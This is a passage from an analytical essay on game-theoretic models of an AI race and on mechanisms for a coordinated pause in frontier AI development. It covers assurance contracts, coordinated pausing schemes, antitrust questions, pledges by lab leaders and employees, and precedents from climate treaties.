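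A country's leader may also value winning differently than the country does. One reader of the post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could allow an individual to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way has a higher W than the public and will prefer a pause only if the risk is higher. The philosophy teacher doubts that government leaders take life extension into account but thinks the heads of AI companies might well do so.

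### Does fear of losing lead to a race or a pause?

People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption and argues that it makes racing a bad idea. Rivals who expected such an advantage might attack the project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and would give whoever commanded it enormous power at home. The paper therefore concludes that states would rather not build superintelligence if they believed others would not, which makes the situation an assurance game (the paper calls it a trust dilemma).

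They also argue that a joint pause is so much better than a joint race that verification could be far from perfect. If their payoff table lists the row player's payoff first, as is usual, pausing is best whatever the rival does, which contradicts their text. If it lists the column player's payoff first, then R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and a country would need to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival would pause for pausing to be the better choice.

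That figure is low because the table makes pausing alone only one point worse than a joint race. Katzke and Futerman also assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, which suggests a much lower S. If S were −50 and the other numbers stayed the same, the required confidence would be 86 per cent. They could reply that a race leading to war or loss of control would be nearly as bad, so P should fall too. If P fell to −49, the required confidence would again be 11 per cent. Their claim about verification therefore depends on how much worse being overtaken is than racing together, not only on how bad the race would be.

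Another example in the same paper points towards strict verification. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. Holding back would be safer only if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent, so the United States would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

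Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack to stop a project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat of attack may therefore do little to discourage racing in the early stages, when a pause would be easiest to arrange. They also report the view that espionage could soon erase any lead, which would make winning less valuable and a joint pause more attractive.

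### Does a second racer add to the danger?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that builds it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to build AGI, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely than the other to build it.

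Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the extra chance of winning is worth more than the shared cost, c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 (A), not being first is worth 40 (B), and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. The extra 20 points are worth 12, or 20 per cent of the difference between A and B. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 12 and an assurance game if it is above 12.

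Pausing alone is never the best choice in this model. Once one country accelerates, both face the full cost c, so the second country adds no danger by accelerating too, and it improves its chance of winning. People who would pause alone usually reject the assumption that a second project adds no danger. If each reckless project adds its own chance of catastrophe, staying out makes the world safer even when a rival continues. Similarly, according to the LessWrong post, if a loser's misaligned AI could still cause a catastrophe, then across a range of high risks pausing would be best whatever the rival did.

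In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the danger comes from whichever state wins. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, while one that pauses has none. A careful state can therefore reduce the danger by beating a careless one. The paper gives formulas for how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning safely, before each choice becomes rational. For two equally capable states they give these results:

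| Assumptions | A joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if catastrophe is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low technical uncertainty | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Losing is less costly, low uncertainty | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

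Between the two figures in each row, the states are in an assurance game. Below the first figure they race, and above the second each pauses regardless of what others do. Uncertainty about the technology favours a pause because a state that cuts corners can't be as confident of winning.

When one state is ahead, the follower has more reason to race. In a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the leader might have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states paused or both raced. If catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader then does best to pause even if its rival races, while the follower does best to race because it has little hope of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It would be a serious problem for a pause led by the United States, because the leader's pause would give the follower its best chance of winning.

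Both papers model something closer to pacing than to a complete halt. A country on the baseline pace in the first paper is still working towards AGI, and a state that "pauses" in the second can still win the race. A state that stopped training would give up more of its chance of winning, so its payoff from stopping alone should be lower than these models suggest.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, so the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Much of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These are signs of concern, but a government can found a safety institute and still think that winning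 is worth the risk.

### Can repeated choices make a pause easier?

Countries choose repeatedly whether to race, and each can respond to what its rival did last year, which sometimes makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy in which both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This threat deters acceleration if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and a country gains more in the meantime from steady development than from a permanent race.

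The threat of punishment weakens as AGI approaches, because the game ends when somebody builds it. A country that expects to win in the next round needn't fear punishment in the one after. Interim returns may also favour racing, especially for companies, which earn money from better models long before anyone builds AGI. If companies lose customers every month they hold back, repeating the game gives them more chances to abandon the pause.

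Risk may also accumulate over the rounds. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. These risks could make a pause more attractive over time, but the threat of punishment is strongest early on. Countries might therefore most want a pause when they are least able to punish one another for breaking it.

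### More than two sides

A pause among several companies is harder to trust than one between two. Suppose a company will pause only if it is at least 40 per cent sure that all its rivals will too, that one company that kept racing would ruin the pause, and that the rivals decide independently. With one rival, a 40 per cent chance that it will pause is enough. With four rivals, each has to be about 80 per cent likely to pause, and with nine, about 90 per cent. A law that stopped all the companies at once would remove most of this difficulty, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

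In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied the same problem in the laboratory by asking players to choose a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, but anyone who chose above it earned less than they would have by matching it. Everyone did best if all chose 7, and no player could then gain by being the only one to switch. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice nevertheless soon fell to 1, while most pairs who kept playing together reached 7.

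In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) attributes the patterns in these experiments to strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the other players will do. The players in large groups had no conflict of interest but still failed to coordinate. However, they couldn't talk to one another and were playing for small sums, whereas companies and governments can negotiate and inspect. Economists also disagree about how common such failures are outside the original experiments. The results support starting with a small group, but they don't show how many parties a pause needs.

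The number of competitors also matters in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest well-known model of an AI race. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety. Taking more precautions slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's level of safety is its probability of avoiding disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

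If capability and skimping on safety matter about equally, enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving enmity cuts the risk to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own.

Information about a rival can increase the danger. With two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when everyone's capability is public, because a leader with a close rival takes less care over safety to stay ahead. Knowing that a rival has stopped raises p, but knowing that it is close behind may make racing more tempting. An inspector could confirm that a training run had stopped without revealing how good the rival's models were.

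Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. This excludes the case in which a disaster would be so bad that both sides would rather pause together, so their model can't show whether such a pause would be stable.

### Which game do Washington and Beijing think they are in?

American politicians and executives often talk as though the country were in a race with China. Rendall and colleagues cite examples including a congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such talk suggests that Washington values winning highly and fears losing, but it doesn't show what Washington would do if it were sure that China had stopped. A country in a race would buy the same chips and make similar speeches whether it wanted to dominate or feared its rival.

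Beijing may value frontier AI less. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues suggest it may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. But critics of a moratorium, according to Roussel and colleagues, point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The announcement is strong evidence of Alibaba's ambitions but weaker evidence of the government's.

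Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the two countries as if in an assurance game. Neither benefits from AI that escapes control, so restraint is rational, but only if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This description is plausible if both governments think a catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh the gain from winning alone, but Wagman offers little evidence that they do.

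Suppose two governments are in an assurance game. Each values a joint pause at 10, racing while the other pauses at 7, both racing at 2, and pausing while the other races at 0. But each thinks the other values racing against a paused rival at 12. Each then expects the other to race whatever happens, so both race and receive 2 instead of 10. Neither discovers its mistake, because the other races, as it predicted. To correct the mistake, a government would have to show that it prefers a joint pause to racing alone, which is hard to do while it is still racing.

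The opposite mistake is also harmful. If China's T is 12 and Washington thinks it is 7, Washington may pause and receive 0 while China races ahead. The loss would depend on how soon Washington noticed and how fast it could resume development.

Jervis's work on the security dilemma helps explain how such mistakes begin. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. According to Jervis, the problem is milder when defence has the advantage and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A frontier training run looks much the same whether a government wants to dominate its rival or only to avoid being dominated. Katzke and Futerman expect the data centres for a superintelligence project to be easy to see, but a satellite cannot show why a government built them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are much harder to count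 than aircraft or missiles. If the United States races because it overestimates China's ambitions, China may start racing in response.

Governments may also sincerely disagree about the risk. With W = 100, R = 60 and K = 100, a country that puts the risk of racing alone at 30 per cent prefers a joint pause (worth 60) to racing alone (worth 40). A country that puts the risk at 10 per cent would expect 80 from racing alone. Better inspections wouldn't persuade the second country to stop, but evidence of danger might, if the country believed it. Wagman acknowledges that when companies leading a race ask everyone to slow down, it is fair to ask whether their safety concerns also serve their competitive interests. Beijing has the same reason to suspect warnings from American companies that are ahead of its own.

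## How would a pledge to pause if others pause work?

If the heads of five AI companies each sincerely pledge to pause once the other four have paused, none of them will pause, because each is waiting for the others. A workable pledge has to begin with a step that is safe to take first, such as signing an agreement that binds its signers only once a stated number or share of parties has signed. Economists call this an assurance contract. Some crowdfunding websites use the same idea, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

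### From signature to release

An assurance contract for a pause would have five stages:

1. Signing. Each company signs the same text, which states what training must stop, whose signatures count, how many it takes and by what date.
2. Verifying who has signed. An auditor or law firm checks that each signature commits the company and announces the total. It could keep the names secret until there are enough, so that no company has to tell its investors too early that it is willing to stop.
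3. Trigger. Once enough companies have signed, the pause starts for all of them on the same day. If the deadline passes first, the signatures lapse and nobody owes anything.
4. Performance. The signers stop the training runs that the text covers, and inspectors check that they have.
5. Release. The signers may resume after a fixed time, or when they meet an agreed safety standard, or if one of them breaks the agreement.

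Irving objected that a conditional pledge would require a company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped. An assurance contract avoids this at the start, since a signature is much easier to check than a halted training run, but the company would face the same problem at the fourth stage.

Vague wording can also keep the trigger from being met. If the text requires "all leading developers" to sign, a company that regrets signing can always name another developer that hasn't. A list of names would prevent this, although it would go out of date as new companies caught up.

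### An example with five developers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race among all five developers is worth 0 to each of them and a pause by all five is worth 10 to each. If four pause and one continues, the four get 4 each and the one that continues gets 14. What a developer should do depends on how many of the other four sign:

| Others who sign | Five needed: sign | Five needed: refuse | Four needed: sign | Four needed: refuse |
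|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 10 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Two or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the contract takes effect only when all five developers sign, signing is never worse than refusing, and no signer has to pause while another developer races. If four signatures are enough, a developer still does better to sign when exactly three others have signed. When all four others have signed, though, it does better to stay out and get a payoff of 14, so each developer wants to be the one left out. If they decide publicly, one after another, the first to refuse convincingly gets that payoff, because the other four then do best to sign without it.

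If the developers decide at the same time, each might refuse in the hope that the others will sign, and too few might sign. Signing raises a developer's payoff by 4 when exactly three of the other four sign and lowers it by 4 when all four do. If each of the others signs with probability q, the expected gain equals the expected loss when 4q³(1 − q) = q⁴, which gives q = 0.8. At that rate, fewer than four developers sign about 26 per cent of the time, and the contract fails even though all five would have preferred a joint pause to a race.

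Requiring all five to sign prevents free riding but gives every developer a veto. Suppose each is independently 90 per cent likely to sign. A contract that needs five signatures then has a 59 per cent chance of taking effect, compared with 92 per cent for one that needs four. The last developer to sign can also demand favours. And if the threshold is so high that nobody expects to reach it, even a firm opponent of a pause can sign without risk. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) comes close to setting such a threshold by wanting every member state of the United Nations to sign its proposed treaty, although it also urges individual countries to act immediately.

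As a compromise, four signatures could start a year-long pause that lapses after two months unless the fifth developer joins. If the payoffs build up evenly over the year, a developer that joins on the last possible day gets about 10.7, compared with 10 for joining at the start. It still gains by delaying, but by less than one point instead of four.

### Paying companies to sign

Even when the contract needs all five developers to sign, they might all fail to do so. A developer that expects one of the others to refuse gains nothing by signing, and it may lose something, for example if signing scares its investors. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises that if too few people sign, those who did will get a refund and a bonus.

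With a bonus worth 1, a developer that signs gets 10 if all the others sign and 1 otherwise, while a developer that refuses gets 0 either way. Signing is now better whatever the others do, which is what "dominant" means in the title. If all five developers see this, they all sign, and the organiser never has to pay. The bonus has to be larger than the cost of signing, so if signing frightens investors and costs a developer 2, a bonus of 1 won't be enough.

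The bonus does not prevent free riding when four signatures are enough, because a developer that expects all four others to sign still prefers 14 to 10. It would also be hard to finance. Tabarrok had in mind an entrepreneur who profits when the contract succeeds, but a pause earns no revenue, so a government or foundation would have to provide the money. Companies of this size would barely notice a small bonus, while a large one could lead four signers to offer the fifth developer a share in return for refusing to sign.

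### Once the pause has begun

An assurance contract settles who moves first, but it doesn't remove the temptation to defect. In the example, a developer that secretly resumes training while the other four stay paused raises its payoff from 10 to 14, so the developers still face a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone were worth only 8, they would be in an assurance game, where none of them would want to cheat and the contract would solve the whole problem.

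In the harder case the contract needs a penalty. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 8, because a 50 per cent chance of losing 8 only cancels the gain of 4 from cheating. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI discuss the difficulty of enforcing such a contract in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. Courts are often reluctant to make a company do what it promised, and award damages instead, so a company with a profitable enough model might simply pay. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied to revenue, or terms of service under which cloud providers would restrict a company's computing during a pause.

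### A pause that starts when someone finds a danger

Alaga and Schuett's own scheme has a different trigger. It begins when a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. The developer stops training that model and similar ones, withholds them from the public and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the result and do the same for their own similar models. They all resume only after the developer has analysed the problem and put safeguards in place. The paper describes four versions:

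| Version | Why developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

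They think the law should eventually require such pauses, but for now they favour the shared auditor as the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

This trigger is easier for companies to accept than a general pause, because they can sign while believing that their models will pass. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Neither the survey nor the paper defines "sufficiently", and the paper calls the threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. Competitors would also have reasons to misuse the trigger. A leading company could declare a danger to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one could do so to catch up.

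The scheme was meant for events like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, but no agreement required anyone else to pause similar models.

### Is a joint pause legal?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement's legality depends almost entirely on how a court classifies it. If its only purpose is to restrict output, it is illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies are therefore on safer legal ground if they fund safety research together and each set their own timetable than if they agree to pause.

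Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected that defence.

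Alaga and Schuett advise companies to make their commitments separately, to communicate through a third party and to avoid retaliating against those that stay out. Much of this advice would weaken an assurance contract, which works because the promises depend on one another and because refusing has consequences. The shared auditor fits the advice best, and Alaga and Schuett imagine that separate contracts with a third party would be lawful, though they say they aren't antitrust experts. A 2000 ruling against the retailer Toys "R" Us gives reason to doubt this. An American appeals court upheld a finding of conspiracy among toy makers that had each made a deal with the retailer on the understanding that the others would do the same, and an assurance contract puts that kind of understanding in writing.

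On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued in federal court in California, claiming that the companies' public support for Amodei's essay was an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination took place largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. These are only allegations, and agreeing with an essay is much less than signing a contract, but a lawyer who reads the complaint may well advise a chief executive not to make a conditional pledge in public.

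By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a specific concern. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance.

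Guidance would help less than an exemption. In 2014 the agencies issued a statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Mondaq considers it a useful model for exchanging technical warnings, but it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development. If the Justice Department wrote a letter saying it had no plans to challenge a pause, private plaintiffs could still sue. An American waiver also would not protect companies from European law, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

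On 3 September, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their statement doesn't mention antitrust law. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before it works on safety. However, much of that work requires no agreement with competitors.

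### What the heads of laboratories have promised

In September 2025, hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London office asked Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to stop too. Some observers thought the demand was clever because DeepMind would give up so little by accepting it. Others replied that the companies would never all agree unless the American government told them to, so it would be better to ask DeepMind to lobby for that.

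Four months later, at Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing. He answered "I think so", but added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. In a newsletter reproduced in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright called this a pretty easy thing to say, since nobody expected the others to be willing.

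Wright is right that Hassabis gave up nothing with his answer. A promise that depends on an unlikely condition is weak evidence of what its maker would do if the condition were met. Still, if five chief executives gave the same answer, somebody could write it up as a contract and ask them to sign. A refusal to sign would be stronger evidence of an executive's intentions than any of the original answers.

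None of them has gone that far. In July, Semafor reported that Hassabis wanted a standards body to examine new models 30 days before launch, and the laboratories to coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. When Amodei published his plan in September, Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed "working through" (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with several other laboratories, but that some might not agree, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). He apparently didn't say how many would be enough. Anthropic has made no promise, but its *When AI builds itself*, quoted by the American foreign-policy think tank CFR, concludes that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries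 to agree.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger. This "stop and assist" clause would reduce the number of competitors but would not pause development, because the leader would continue with OpenAI's help. The clause depends on one rival's progress, so OpenAI does not have to wait for a group to form. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. Many people at OpenAI might say that Anthropic meets the description, or will soon, yet the two companies are still competing.

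Company safety frameworks contain the opposite kind of condition, which can loosen a company's commitments because of what its competitors do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year warned that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 no longer commits the company to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

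Under a pledge to pause, companies become more careful if enough others do, whereas an escape clause can let a single careless company release the rest from their safeguards. If four rivals each independently have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their safeguards, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will not, which would trigger the clause. If several companies have such clauses, each one that relaxes its safeguards gives the next a reason to follow. The companies can reply that strict rules at one laboratory achieve little when a competitor has already released something equally dangerous, which may be true of that danger.

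### Employees who would stop together

The most prominent collective statement by employees, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, asked for less than a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers did not promise to do anything themselves. The letter says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

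The list of signatories shows where support for a conditional pledge might come from. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and reproduces estimates that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and DeepMind. Almost nobody from Musk's company had signed, so a pledge that needed every laboratory would have failed there. Many signatories also withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Signing therefore carried little risk at those two companies, but a walkout would be riskier.

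A proposal from May 2026 would have asked researchers at frontier companies to promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a certain number of months if enough of their peers at all the companies made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would first establish what conditions people would accept. A website would then show how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies, so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect and prepare. The provisional list covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

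The proposal's author wanted feedback and was not in a position to organise the pledge. One unsolved problem was how to confirm that a signer worked at a frontier company without their employer finding out that they had signed. Signers could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, while researchers in China might face worse consequences. An assurance contract only ensures that enough others walk out too, so the pledge would probably also need a fund to support those who lost their income.

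A walkout may also become less effective as AI does more of the work. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own systems. But it also reported that Claude was still far behind people in deciding which goals were worth pursuing, so a walkout by senior researchers would still slow the company down.

### The European Union's conditional climate offer

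Governments have also made conditional offers, including Russia's on the New START nuclear treaty. The European Union's climate offer is a useful test because it stood for years and its outcome is known. In March 2007 the Union's leaders committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever others did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

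Other countries had the chance to take up the offer at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009. The United States proposed to cut its emissions to about 17 per cent below their 2005 level, which would have put them only a few per cent below their 1990 level. China promised to emit less carbon for each unit of economic output, so its total emissions could continue to grow. In May 2010 the European Commission concluded that others had not met the conditions for a 30 per cent cut. Two months later the US Senate gave up on the bill that would have capped American emissions, and the Union kept its target at 20 per cent.

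Part of the problem was that the leaders hadn't said what percentage would count as "comparable" or what an "adequate" contribution was, so no other government could know exactly what it had to do to trigger the larger cut. The Union also decided for itself whether its condition had been met, and some of its members, including Poland, opposed a tighter target. A precise condition would have made it harder for reluctant members to argue that it had not been met.

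But a precise condition would probably have failed too, because the Union was offering so little. Its emissions in 1990 were about 5.6 billion tonnes, so the extra ten percentage points came to some 560 million tonnes a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world emissions in 2010. No American senator was going to accept an unpopular law in return for that. The Europeans could have borne the cost of the larger cut, since their emissions had fallen by about 30 per cent by 2020, though the pandemic contributed at the end.

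The unconditional 20 per cent was the part of the offer that worked, and the Union delivered it without waiting for anyone. Anthropic's position is similar in form, since it has promised a short wait after each major model and wants a law to impose a longer one on everybody. It may have more to bargain with than the Union did, because few companies can train frontier models. A halt by one of the leaders would remove much of the pressure on the others, if they want that relief.

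## Who would have to take part for a pause to hold?

In the example of five developers, none was tempted to stay out when the contract needed all five signatures, but the temptation returned when four were enough. Governments writing a treaty also have to choose whose signatures to require. There are almost 200 states, and most could never train a frontier model, so governments have to decide which ones the pause would fail without.

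### Why stable coalitions are often small

The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that usually very few countries would stay in a treaty that nobody could force them to keep. In a simplified version of his model, ten countries share a pollution problem. Cutting pollution costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 4 to each of the ten, so a country that cuts alone loses 6. Three countries that cut together gain 2 each. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop cutting, so none of the three wants to leave. But a fourth country gets 12 by staying out and only 6 by joining. The treaty therefore stops growing at three members, although each country would gain 30 if all ten took part.

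A larger coalition can hold together when there is less to gain. If each cut is worth 1.2 to every country instead of 4, nine countries will stay in the treaty, but each gains only 0.8.

A participation threshold can change this. If the treaty takes effect only once all ten countries have joined, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 30. No country then gains by free riding, and they only have to coordinate on joining. But if one country refuses, the other nine might drop the threshold, because they still gain 26 each by going ahead without it. The country that refused then gets 36.

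A ratification threshold works best for parties whose absence would make the others give up. A treaty that requires both the United States and China to ratify is believable, because neither is likely to halt while the other continues. Requiring Portugal to ratify would not be believable, because nobody would expect the other two to resume training if it didn't.

An AI pause also differs from a pollution treaty, in which every cut helps a little, because one capable holdout could cancel most of the benefit. If the holdout's AI escaped control, the holdout could lose that benefit along with everyone else. A state that believed this would have less reason to stay out.

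### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of thresholds in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. An equal share of that target was 15 chips, which cost a player €6. Most groups reached the target.

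In another version, where the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed, and groups usually contributed so little that the loss was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss harmed cooperation much less.

The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold, the 150th chip saves its buyer €15. With an unknown one, each €1 chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and returns the usual 5 cents, for a total of 20 cents. The group gains €2 from the same chip, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. By this arithmetic, buying the chip pays off for the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds spans fewer than about 16 chips. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found a sharp change in behaviour between narrow and wide ranges.

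A pause has two thresholds. The legal one determines when the treaty takes effect, and negotiators can set it exactly, for example at 90 per cent of the world's AI chips. The other is the amount of compute outside the pause below which outsiders can't build a dangerous model. Nobody knows that amount, and it falls as training methods improve. A state could therefore know precisely when the treaty would bind it without knowing whether the treaty would work. The students who held back in experiments were playing for small sums, but their reason for doing so would apply to governments too.

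### How three treaties took effect

Three environmental treaties combined a count of members with a share of the problem:

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 members with two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled | Under 16 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 members, including industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Over 7 years |
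| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 members with 55 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions | Under 11 months |

If a treaty takes effect only once it has a minimum number of members that together account for a minimum share of the problem, a few large countries can't launch it by themselves, and neither can many small ones whose participation would leave the problem untouched.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how a participation threshold can give one country a veto. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by countries that produced at least 55 per cent of the industrialised countries' emissions. The United States produced about 36 per cent and Russia about 17, so after the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the others couldn't reach the threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.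 The threshold also represented a smaller share of global emissions than 55 per cent suggests, because it left out China and every other developing country.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so its rule for entering into force can't be the only reason they joined. The nuclear test-ban treaty requires ratification by all of 44 named states, rather than by states that account for a set share of the regulated activity.

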